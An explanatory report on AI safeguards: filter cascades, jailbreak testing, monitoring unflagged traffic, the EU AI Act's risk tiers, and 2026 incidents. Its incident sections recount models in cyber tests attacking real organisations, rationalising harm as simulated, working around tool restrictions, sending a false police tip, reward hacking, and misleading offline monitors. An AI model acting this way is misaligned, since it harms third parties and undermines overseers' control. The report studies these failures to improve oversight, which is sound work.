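Their results also suggest that both stages flag many of the same harmless messages. The single filter refused 0.038% of live traffic, and the cascade with a small classifier in front refused 0.036%. If the stages' errors had been independent, screening out 90% of the traffic first should have removed about 90% of the false alarms. The comparison is rough because the second-stage model also changed, but it suggests that the example's fall from 10,000 false alarms to 200 is much too optimistic. The large, well-supported benefit of the cascade is that it uses much less compute.

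The successor may be harder to break, but that is less certain. Testers found one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the rebuilt older system. At the older system's rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up about four on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. Nobody in the test found a universal jailbreak, but expert testers outside the bounty programme had found some for the earlier cascade that did not use a probe, with considerable effort and automated tools.

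### New attacks and narrow topics

Attackers can keep trying until something works, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon reported a way past Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity filters. The US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone until 1 July. Anthropic said weaker models could do everything the researchers had got Fable 5 to do, but it still trained a new classifier. This classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding.

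Anthropic had already set Fable 5's filters to block many requests that were probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. With this margin, a jailbreak that gets only slightly past the filter reaches harmless material instead of dangerous material. Jailbreaks can also make a model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested two on Claude Opus 4, whose accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74% to 49% with one and 32% with the other. The gap between the two suggests that attackers could find others that reduce accuracy less.

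Developers also have to repair their filters quickly. By February 2026, more than 100 people a month were taking part in Anthropic's bounty programme, which paid up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak. Anthropic knew of no public universal jailbreak that worked against its filters, but admitted it was slower than it had hoped to fix those it had found privately. Its own searches also miss some jailbreaks, and according to the blog post *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute seems much better at finding new ones than Anthropic's other channels.

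A filter trained to recognise chemical weapons may not detect a cyberattack. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes running several classifiers at once, each designed to detect a particular type of harm. A danger that nobody listed may have no filter. False alarms also add up across filters, so ten filters that each wrongly refuse 0.05% of requests could together wrongly refuse up to 0.5%.

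A very broad filter also blocks legitimate requests. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because the alternative was to delay the release by weeks or months. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that retraining the classifier later reduced blocked biology requests by about 85%. The system sends blocked requests to Claude Opus 5, a model with weaker biological abilities, instead of refusing them. Users therefore get a somewhat worse answer when the filter raises a false alarm, which makes a broad filter easier to justify. But after the August 2026 update the filter still blocked requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Anthropic said it would address this by giving vetted users access.

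### Checking the messages that no filter flagged

In the example, a developer who studied only the escalated messages would find nine harmful ones, eight of them blocked, and would never learn of the tenth. To estimate what the first stage misses, someone has to review a random sample of unflagged messages. Red-teaming cannot replace this review, because it measures how well the filter handles attacks the testers thought of, and real users may try others.

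A small random sample of unflagged messages can show that the filter is missing many harmful ones, but harmful messages are so rare that the sample cannot rule out a smaller failure. If reviewers read 1,000 unflagged messages and find nothing harmful, they can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 0.3% are harmful, which could still be up to about 29,000 of the 9.8 million. To show with the same confidence that fewer than ten are harmful, they would have to read about 2.5 million.

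A strong model can read far more messages than people can, so staff need to check only the ones it flags. It should differ from the filters it is checking, because if both miss the same harmful messages, the estimate of how many the filters miss will be too low. The developer can also sample more heavily from messages that scored just below the threshold and correct for the uneven sampling afterwards. This is similar to the square-root rule, under which riskier people get more checks. Every message still needs some chance of being sampled, or the developer will never examine part of the traffic.

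Reviewing raw traffic can also reveal that a filter is not running. The eleven-month gap that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 affected platforms where contractors converse with its models and give feedback. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that about 50,000 people had access to these platforms. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the recording of flags, so reviewers had no flagged chats to examine. If staff had checked whether the filters had run on even a few randomly chosen exchanges, they could have found the fault within weeks.

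Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 scan everything people had written on those platforms during the gap. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from red-teaming. *AI AgentSecurity & Supply Chain* (2026) reports that staff read those 62 and found no misuse that had given an attacker practical help. The result is reassuring about this incident, although it depends on how well Sonnet 5 recognises dangerous requests. The scan was possible only because Anthropic had kept the transcripts.

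Before the discovery, Anthropic had been relying less on reviewing traffic after the fact. In May 2025 it planned to use stronger classifiers offline, where they have more time and computing power, to look for jailbreaks the live filters had missed. By February 2026 it had "de-emphasized" this work because it had not led to enough useful action. Anthropic did regularly send identical test prompts to its own platform and two cloud services to check that the filters blocked the same content on each. Such tests cannot find a fault on a platform they leave out.

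A review that finds nothing to act on can still be worth doing if it helps the developer better estimate how much the filters miss. Anthropic has since expanded its use of offline monitoring to address a different danger, the actions of its own models. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes extending this monitoring to most of the company's internal use of frontier agents.

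## The 2026 incidents during AI safety tests

When testers measure whether a model can break into computer systems, they often run it without its cyber safeguards, because a filter that stopped every attempt would hide most of what the model can do. They rely on a sandbox to contain it. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that models in such tests had attacked, or tried to attack, real organisations.

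### How the models reached real systems

OpenAI was the first to disclose an incident, on 21 July. Several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw. They then entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models and datasets.

The news prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says the company began the search on 23 July, stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day, and had identified three incidents by the next day. In each, a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. The first two organisations Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic found a fourth incident in August.

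All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a target machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The security company Irregular had built the environments. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, so these models, unlike OpenAI's, did not have to break out of anything to reach the internet. The prompts also did not limit where the models could look.

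The table combines the July report with a longer assessment that Anthropic published on 9 September.

| Model | Runs | What it did | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Broke into third parties' systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic had not yet studied this in depth |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Attacked a company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached several hundred rows of production data | Recognised that the company was real and carried on |
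| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed, and used stolen credentials to enter a security company's database | Kept reasoning that the internet was simulated |
| Internal research model | 1 | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped after concluding that the target was real |

AISI's case differed because the internet connection was deliberate. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute tests models with open internet access and some safety filters disabled to find out how people could misuse them. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data transfers from its research systems. An agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs, according to the institute's count, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity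 Challenges*. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. The attempts failed and AISI knew of no resulting harm, according to its technical paper, quoted by the programmer Willison (2026).

OpenAI later reported that its models had also reached the public internet through a misconfigured test environment at Irregular. When several developers rely on the same contractor, one mistake can remove the main safeguard from all their tests.

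### What Anthropic had left lightly guarded

Anthropic had spent much of 2026 strengthening its security. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, set its computing clusters to block outbound traffic by default, and put sandboxes or classifiers on the most autonomous agents used inside the company. At the end of August, it concluded that this work had missed evaluations, especially those in third-party environments. It had monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts, after the tests finished.

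This was a risk-stratified policy that put a dangerous setting in a tier with light scrutiny. A test range looks safe when the companies in it are fictional, and Anthropic now says it has to change how it judges such threats as models improve. Someone still has to check the setting in which a model runs, though this should be easier than checking the model's intentions. A model used the open connection in January, but neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about it until July.

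Reviewing a sample afterwards offers little protection against rare events. Suppose Anthropic had reviewed a random 10% of transcripts (an invented figure). The sample would have had about a 52% chance of including at least one of the seven dangerous runs, and a 10% chance of including the single Mythos 5 run. Even then, the review would have come too late to stop the attack, because the malicious package was online for only about an hour. A review weeks later can help prevent another incident, but it removes almost none of the harm from the first.

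The tests also lacked protections that Anthropic could have kept. It had good reason to remove the cyber filters, which would have interfered with measuring what the models could do. But it could have blocked access to the real internet, and used a monitor to end any run in which the model left the exercise, without distorting the results on fictional targets. Anthropic had relied mainly on the configuration of the environment and had no second safeguard ready when that failed.

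### Searching 481 million transcripts

After the July discovery, Anthropic had to find a handful of dangerous runs among a huge number of harmless ones. Its first scan covered 141,006 evaluation runs in which Anthropic thought Claude could have reached the internet. To disclose the incidents quickly, Anthropic relied on an AI agent to search the runs, and the agent missed a set of transcripts from runs that also turned out to have internet access.

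Anthropic noticed the omission while assembling transcripts to share with METR, the outside evaluator. One of the missing transcripts contained the January incident. The first scan had found the other three of the four incidents now known. It missed the January incident because it did not cover that transcript, so a more accurate reader would not have helped.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from non-cyber evaluations, training environments and subagents (which handle parts of a larger task). A first stage that used little compute checked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for a closer reading.

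| | First scan | Second scan |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts covered | 141,006 | About 481 million |
| Escalated to a second stage | – | 9.2 million (about 2%) |
| Incidents found | 3 | 4, all already known |
| Dangerous runs in those incidents | 6 | 7 |
| Transcripts covered per dangerous run | About 23,500 | About 69 million |
| Escalated transcripts per dangerous run | – | About 1.3 million |

The first stage saved a great deal of work by narrowing 481 million transcripts to 9.2 million. A person reading 200 transcripts a day would need about 126 years to read the smaller set and more than 6,500 years to read the full set. The low yield of one dangerous run per 1.3 million escalated transcripts is not a fault, because escalation meant only that a transcript contained signs of internet access, which are usually innocent.

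These figures do not show how many incidents the scan missed. To calculate its sensitivity, Anthropic would need to know the number of dangerous runs in all 481 million transcripts, including the 472 million that the first stage did not escalate. If those 472 million contained seven more dangerous runs, the scan's sensitivity would be 50%, but the table would be the same.

Finding all four known incidents again is some evidence that the scan works, but a scan with only a 47% chance of finding each incident would still find all four about one time in 20. These incidents may also be unusually easy to find, since the models worked for hours and attacked outside systems repeatedly.

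The lack of new incidents is also encouraging. If many similar incidents remained, a wide second scan that was independent of the first should have found some of them. Ecologists use this reasoning to estimate the size of an animal population by catching and marking some animals, then checking how many in a second catch are already marked. If all of them are, as with the incidents in the second scan, that suggests few others exist. However, both scans depended on identifying internet access, so both could have missed a transcript that recorded such access in an unusual way.

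Anthropic also found a more specific reason to worry about shared blind spots when it tested new offline monitors on the incidents. The monitors missed the Mythos 5 attack, the case that concerned Anthropic most, because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated and the harm as not real. The scan did find this attack, so Claude was not misled in that case, but another persuasive transcript might mislead it, and the total would not show it.

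As with filters, a random sample of the transcripts that the first stage did not escalate could reveal a large gap, such as a whole class of transcripts in a format that the first stage could not read. But even if Claude read a million of them reliably and found no incidents, Anthropic could be 95% confident only that fewer than about 1,400 of the 472 million contained one.

The rate of one run in 69 million is also weak evidence of how a model will behave when it has the opportunity to do harm. In most of the transcripts, nobody had told the model to attack anything, and in many it probably had no internet access. AISI gave its models both an attack task and internet access, and about 8% of runs involved unsanctioned actions. The two rates measure different things, because AISI included failed attempts and Anthropic was looking for incidents as serious as its first three. Even so, a developer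 deciding whether to connect a cyber test to the internet should give more weight to AISI's figure.

### Why the audits before release gave no warning

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The prompts had told the models they had no internet access, so the models had some reason to treat what they found as part of the exercise. The company was also somewhat reassured that its internal research model, the most recent of the three in that report, had stopped on its own.

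By September, Anthropic had changed its assessment. It now says it should not have relied on what the models wrote to make such strong claims about what they believed. It identified two kinds of misalignment. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. The other is recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to finish a task.

Several experiments support the new assessment, especially for Mythos 5. Anthropic showed individual outputs from the incident, without the preceding context, to separate copies of the model. These copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real than the model had been during the attack. Anthropic also restarted the run from various points with added clues that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often, but it stopped attacking only when the evidence was unambiguous.

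The other models responded differently. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The internal model may have stopped only by chance, since it continued the attack in most reruns. The July explanation is therefore incomplete, though not wrong. Closing the internet connection would have prevented all four incidents, but it would not have changed how the models behaved when they were unsure whether their actions were real.

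Anthropic's pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe, though the company had already seen milder forms. An earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, had recklessly searched for user credentials, and Claude Fable 5 had rationalised fixing prices in a simulated business. But Anthropic had never tested its models on a cyber exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within its permitted scope.

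The gap came from not testing the right scenario, rather than from running too few tests. In a later simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, the model took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. At that rate, two runs would reveal the behaviour 96% of the time. Kaur's calculations concern harm that appears once in hundreds or thousands of prompts, which a developer is more likely to find by running more prompts. Here, a million more runs of the old tests might have found nothing, while a few runs of the right scenario would probably have revealed the behaviour. However, Anthropic designed that scenario after the incident, which is far easier than anticipating it.

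Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took harmful actions in about 30% of runs. They did so only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true in this case, so the rate on real systems is unclear. Anthropic has added such scenarios to its pre-release tests but expects that other gaps remain.

Anthropic thinks these behaviours are unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack. It found no sign that the models coordinated with others, pursued goals beyond the exercise or tried to hide what they had done. Its released models have safeguards that the tests lacked. Fable 5's cyber filters would have blocked the three incidents in the July report, and the classifiers that block dangerous actions in Anthropic's coding product would have blocked two of the three. These findings support keeping heavier safeguards on cyber tests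 than on everyday conversations, but they do not justify leaving everyday use unmonitored.

METR agreed to investigate all four incidents independently. The agreement initially ran for eight weeks and could be extended. It gave METR access to transcripts outside the period of the incidents and allowed Anthropic's staff to share confidential information. The wider access to transcripts matters because those Anthropic had already flagged would let METR judge how serious the known incidents were, but not estimate how many others Anthropic had missed.

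### Correct flags that reviewers dismissed

Anthropic missed some problems even though a monitor had detected them. During reinforcement learning, a model practises in training environments that set tasks and score the results. If an environment is flawed, the model may learn to score highly without doing the task, which is called reward hacking. Anthropic used automated monitors to flag flawed environments, and people decided how to respond to each flag.

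By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could check them. In April it froze changes to them for about a month, rebuilt its review process, and flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults such as reward hacking and broken tasks. It also found that reviewers had dismissed some correct flags as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

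Such dismissals lower the sensitivity of the whole process, however good the monitor is. Suppose the monitor flags 80% of flawed environments and reviewers wrongly dismiss 30% of those flags (both figures are invented). The process then removes only 56% of the flawed environments. Publishing only the monitor's sensitivity would make the process look much better than it is.

Reviewers who see many false alarms may come to expect them. In this case, though, the base rate of flawed environments was probably quite high. If 10% of environments are flawed, about 64% of the flags raised by the test in the 1,000-deployment example are correct, compared with 25% at that example's base rate of 2%. Wrongly dismissing a flag can also do more harm than a false alarm, because pausing one environment among many does little damage to training, while a model can learn bad habits from a flawed one.

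Anthropic tested how harmful such habits can be by training a model on 80 environments that earlier models had exploited or that reviewers had found to be exploitable. In simulations, the model tended to break out of its sandbox, attack other systems and tamper with its own reward. Several public Claude models misbehaved less, as did the same model before this training. Training only on flawed environments is an extreme case, since Anthropic's production models learn mostly from environments that have passed review.

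It is uncertain whether the dismissed flags contributed to the summer's incidents. In August, Anthropic suspected that flawed environments were partly to blame. Its September assessment found examples of biased reasoning during training, but they did not become more common as training went on, and the company could not identify a single root cause. It is now making it harder for reviewers to dismiss a flag, which alone would lengthen a queue that was already too long. It is also working with the people who build the environments to reduce false alarms.

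### A false tip from a small model

Anthropic later extended its search beyond cybersecurity. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes less severe cases. Claude models had run commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw, worked around restrictions to reach data, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies.

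In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July it found a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a tip, claiming to recall someone near the scene who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police. The police learned of it from Anthropic on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent it, and called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

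According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had forbidden the model to sign in to websites, open accounts, give personal details, buy anything or make destructive submissions, but had not ruled out submitting forms. A list of forbidden actions allows everything else, including harmful actions its writers did not foresee. A list of permitted actions would have been safer here, but it would have made it harder to explore what the model could do on unfamiliar websites.

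Anthropic did not consider Haiku 4.5 especially dangerous and released it under ASL-2 rather than the stricter ASL-3. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) places it in the company's small, fast class. The lighter tier did not cause the false tip, because the extra safeguards at ASL-3 do not cover false statements on web forms. But a model's tier for one danger is little guide to its other dangers, and a weak model can send a false tip about as easily as a strong one.

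Anthropic searched the highest-risk transcripts first. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, reports that it began with cyber evaluations, where internet access should have been disabled. It then searched other tests in which Claude could have gone online, looking first for incidents as serious as those of the summer and later for milder ones. This order made sense if an undiscovered intrusion could still be doing damage, but it meant that milder cases took longer to find. The October report does not say how many incidents there were or how many transcripts were reviewed, so readers cannot estimate how common the behaviour was.

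Most of the cases involved what Anthropic calls persistence, in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot complete a task. Anthropic considers these cases significantly less severe than the cyber incidents, and their practical effects were minimal. But the models overstepped limits in settings where nobody had asked for an attack, so safeguards that covered only cyber tests would have missed these cases.

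### From guarding risky tests to disconnecting them all

Anthropic first tightened safeguards on the tests it considered most dangerous. It paused cyber evaluations of unreleased models, moved high-risk internal evaluations to stronger sandboxes, and built a classifier to detect attempts to escape a test or signs of unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks an action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also paused riskier training environments for several weeks while it built a version of the classifier for them, which had to avoid rewarding models for evading it.

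Anthropic also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices:

- Run tests in a hardened sandbox, with no internet access by default, and verify the configuration before each evaluation.
- Have the model try to escape the sandbox first, under close human supervision.
- Confirm that the exercise has a solution, because models tend to look elsewhere when it does not.
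- State which targets and actions are permitted, and phrase limits as instructions instead of claims about the environment.
- Monitor each run live and end it if the model goes outside its permitted scope.

The fourth practice addresses a weakness in the original prompts. If a prompt says "You do not have internet access" and the model finds a working connection, it can conclude that the prompt is mistaken or that the connection is part of a simulation. An instruction not to use the internet still applies in both cases. The practices are uniform within a high-risk group. Every partner running cyber tests with its own tools must follow them, but ordinary customers using models with safeguards do not have to.

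In October, Anthropic went further and switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It said it would keep access off until it had confirmed that its new monitoring could reliably catch such behaviour. The monitoring had blocked every case in the October report, but Anthropic already knew about those cases, so this did not show whether the monitoring would catch new ones.

The restriction has little effect on many evaluations. Mathematics tests rarely need the live web, and most cyber exercises are supposed to run without it. The restriction mainly limits tests in which Anthropic had deliberately enabled access to grade Claude on real-world tasks. A stored copy of a website can't fully reproduce what happens when a model fills in a form, meets an unfamiliar restriction or contacts a service that has changed since the test was written. Customers' agents will still encounter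 these situations, and if Anthropic cannot observe the resulting mistakes during testing, some of them may first appear after release.

Simulated websites may also distort the results. In the cyber incidents, models excused harmful actions by appealing to the idea that they were in a simulation. If every test is simulated and the models can tell, developers learn less about how the models would act when they know the consequences are real. Tests on the live internet would reveal more about this, but they put other people's systems at risk without the owners' consent.

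How long the restriction is worth keeping depends on how good the monitoring is. Suppose 1% of the tests that need live access would lead to a harmful action (another invented figure). If a monitor stopped half of these actions, one test in 200 would still cause harm, so the restriction would be worthwhile if an incident did more than 200 times as much damage as losing one realistic test. If the monitor stopped 95%, that threshold would rise to 2,000 times. Better monitoring therefore strengthens the case for restoring live access to the tests that need it, while the others can stay offline with little loss.

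## Risk tiers in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, puts risk tiers into law, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI wrote their own capability thresholds and can change them. The Act sorts AI systems by their purpose and general-purpose models by how much computation went into training them, both of which are indirect measures of danger.

### Tiers for uses

The European Commission's *AI Act* overview describes four levels of risk for uses of AI. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, changed several dates. The table is current as of early December 2026.

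| Tier | Examples | Duties | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Social scoring, emotion recognition at work, "nudifier" apps | Complete ban | February 2025; 2 December 2026 for nudifier apps and AI-generated child abuse material |
| High-risk | Sorting CVs, marking exams, scoring credit, assisting surgery | Risk management, records, human oversight and a conformity check before sale | 2 December 2027, postponed from August 2026; for AI in regulated products, 2 August 2028, postponed from August 2027 |
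| Transparency | Chatbots, deepfakes | Tell users that they are dealing with AI, and label generated content | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for machine-readable labels from older systems |
| Minimal risk | Spam filters, video games | No extra duties | – |

The same language model can fall into one tier when an employer uses it to rank job applicants and another when a cook uses it to plan dinner. Hospitals similarly require more protection for a surgeon than for a nurse taking a pulse.

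Providers do much of the classification themselves. A provider can decide that its system falls outside the high-risk tier because, for example, the system performs only a narrow procedural task. According to the law firm Cooley, the Commission proposed that such providers no longer have to register their systems in an EU database, but Parliament and the member states rejected this. Regulators therefore have a list of systems that providers judged not to be high-risk, and can check a sample for high-risk systems that were misclassified.

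The amending law also tried to reduce false positives. A product whose AI only assists users or improves performance no longer automatically counts as high-risk if a malfunction would not endanger anyone. Most machinery now falls under its own safety regulation. Companies no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI, a duty that had applied to every tier. Instead, the Commission and the member states must help companies teach it.

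The postponement of the high-risk duties matters more than these adjustments. Lawmakers delayed them because the technical standards that companies needed to show compliance were not ready. The law classes software for ranking job applicants as high-risk, for example, but companies that sell it do not have to meet that tier's requirements until December 2027. Cooley adds that a system lawfully on sale before its deadline can stay on sale without meeting the new duties unless its design materially changes. Some high-risk systems may therefore operate without the law's safeguards for years.

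### Tiers for models

A general-purpose model has so many uses that its intended use is a poor guide to its risks, so the Act has separate rules for these models. The Commission's guidelines generally classify a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can generate language, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*.

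Every provider of a general-purpose AI model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used to train it. Providers of free, open-source models are exempt from most of the documentation unless the model poses systemic risk. These near-uniform duties began in August 2025, but some providers have not met them. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* found a training summary for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna but none for the more capable GPT-5.6 Sol. AIAL acknowledges that OpenAI might not need a separate summary for Sol if it is built on Luna.

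Providers have further duties for a model presumed to carry systemic risk because its training took more than 10^25 operations. According to The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025), they must evaluate the model, attack it to find weaknesses, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) lists cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and threats to fundamental rights among the risks.

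The amending law did not change these duties or their dates. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, test models itself, order corrections and impose fines. WSGR Data Advisor (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### How well computation sorts models

A developer knows how much computation a model's training will use before the model exists, an advantage no capability test can match. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, which reproduces the Act's explanatory text, notes that developers plan large training runs and allocate the computing power well in advance. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the computation threshold. Measuring computation also costs almost nothing, and a model cannot lower the figure by deliberately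 underperforming.

A developer can still stay below the threshold by training a slightly smaller model. A common rule of thumb estimates the operations needed for training as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) times the number of tokens (pieces of text) it learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold of 10^25. With 17 trillion tokens it needs 1.02 × 10^25 and falls into the upper tier, though the two models would probably have much the same abilities.

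The larger problem is that developers keep finding ways to get more ability out of each computing operation. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) warned that more efficient training, distillation (training a small model on a larger one's output) and reinforcement learning were all undermining the compute threshold. The Act counts compute used for fine-tuning and other improvements made before release, but a short period of reinforcement learning may add a great deal of skill while barely changing the total.

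A model can do better on hard problems without further training if it spends longer reasoning before it answers, and that computation does not count towards the threshold. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* cites large recent gains in mathematics, software and science from this method and from post-training, and concludes that rules based only on the scale of training are likely to be incomplete.

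If the computation needed to reach a given ability fell by two-thirds each year (an invented rate), then after two years a developer could match a model at the threshold with about 1.1 × 10^24 operations, and the new model would fall in the lower tier. An older model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations would stay in the upper tier even if many lower-tier models were more capable. A fixed threshold therefore produces more false negatives and more false positives as methods improve.

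The European Commission's *Recital 111* describes the computation threshold as an initial one, to be adjusted as technology changes and supplemented with tests of capability, and its *Article 51* makes the Commission responsible for updating it when necessary. In October 2025 the Commission's research arm published six reports on how to regulate these models, covering the computation threshold, safety benchmarks and the number of people a model reaches, according to MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025). But the threshold was still 10^25 in the version of the Act in force on 27 July 2026.

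### Correcting a wrong classification

A provider whose model passes the threshold can argue that the model should not be in the upper tier. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the provider has the burden of proving that, "exceptionally", the model poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. Technology's Legal Edge (2025) explains that the argument has to rest on the model's capabilities. If the provider fails to convince the Commission, the model stays in the tier.

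Providers of models below the threshold must still notify the Commission if tests show "high impact capabilities". The Commission can also designate a model as a systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII* lists the criteria, which include the model's size, its training data, the computation used, benchmark results, and how many businesses and people use the model. A provider with new reasons can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months.

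These two corrections are unlikely to work equally well. A provider wrongly placed in the upper tier knows its own model and saves money by objecting, but one wrongly left in the lower tier has no such incentive, so the Commission may have to identify the model on its own. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit responsible for evaluations has 36 staff.

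It is unclear whether the Commission has yet designated any model below the threshold or accepted a provider's rebuttal. *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) describes an internal document from February that lowered the priority of work on the designation criteria.

The Commission has used its other powers. In late August it confirmed that it had asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and about 30 other providers for information, according to Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary on unreleased models. The first request concerned systemic risk and followed the summer's incidents. In September a spokesman said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

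Those incidents also exposed a gap that changing the threshold would not close. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were still in internal testing, so Huxiu argues that it is open to interpretation whether the duties on testing, security and incident reports applied to them. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic in October, with the same question unresolved. Since a model can do serious damage before release, its market release date is a poor guide to when scrutiny should begin.

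### Evidence borrowed from a similar model

Providers in the upper tier can show they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drew up and the Commission published in July 2025. The Code lets a provider do less work on a new model if it closely resembles one already judged safe. This comparison is separate for each risk, so a model might get lighter treatment for biological weapons but not for cyberattacks.

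The older model, called a safe reference model, must have gone through the Code's full risk assessment or have been on the market before the Code appeared. The provider must know it well and have no good reason to think its risks unacceptable. The new model then has to meet three conditions:

- The provider foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from minor gains that do not materially raise the risk.
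- The provider knows of no difference in design, behaviour, access to tools or safeguards that would be likely to increase the risk.

A provider that meets these conditions can, for instance, skip the independent external evaluation that the Code otherwise expects. This is sensible for a smaller version of a tested model, where a second full evaluation would probably reveal little. Skipping it also frees evaluators to work on models that are really new.

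The main danger is that any mistake in assessing the old model carries over to the new one. Anthropic's audits missed the recklessness that some models showed in the summer's incidents, and a similar model would have looked just as safe on the same tests. Models that qualify only because they were already on the market are an even weaker basis for comparison, because nobody may have assessed them under the Code. Small gains could also accumulate if providers compared each model with its immediate predecessor. Five successive gains of 4% compound to about 22%.

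### How much testing the law can demand

EU law requires regulators to act proportionately, which limits how much testing they can impose. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues work out what this means for AI in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (*Science*, February 2026). Several of them, including both lead authors, work at the AI Office but wrote in a personal capacity.

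They apply three legal tests to an evaluation. It must be suitable, meaning it reveals enough about the risk. It must be necessary, meaning a less burdensome evaluation would not reveal as much. And its burden must not clearly outweigh its benefit. The burden includes computing costs, staff time, and intrusions such as access to sensitive parts of a model.

Mougan and colleagues judge an evaluation's suitability by whether it is realistic, rigorous, specific to the risk and able to detect meaningful changes in performance. A test that every new model passes does not meet the last requirement, and neither does one so hard that every model scores zero.

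One recommended approach is to start with tests that take little effort. If a model clearly fails a simplified task, it is unlikely to manage the real one, and the evaluation can stop. If the result is unclear or suggests danger, the evaluators move on to harder and more realistic tests until they are confident enough in their estimate of the risk. The Code of Practice similarly calls for more extensive evaluations depending on the results of lighter ones.

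One example is an attacker who uses a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. The HonestCyberEval test points the model to the code that contains the flaw, so failure is evidence that the model could not carry out the attack, but success does not show that it could find the flaw unaided. BountyBench has a wider range of tasks and is closer to a security expert's work, but it is harder to set up. CyberGym covers many more flaws, which makes its results statistically firmer, and it appears to be the most expensive of the three. A regulator might require HonestCyberEval and add the other two only if there were signs of higher risk.

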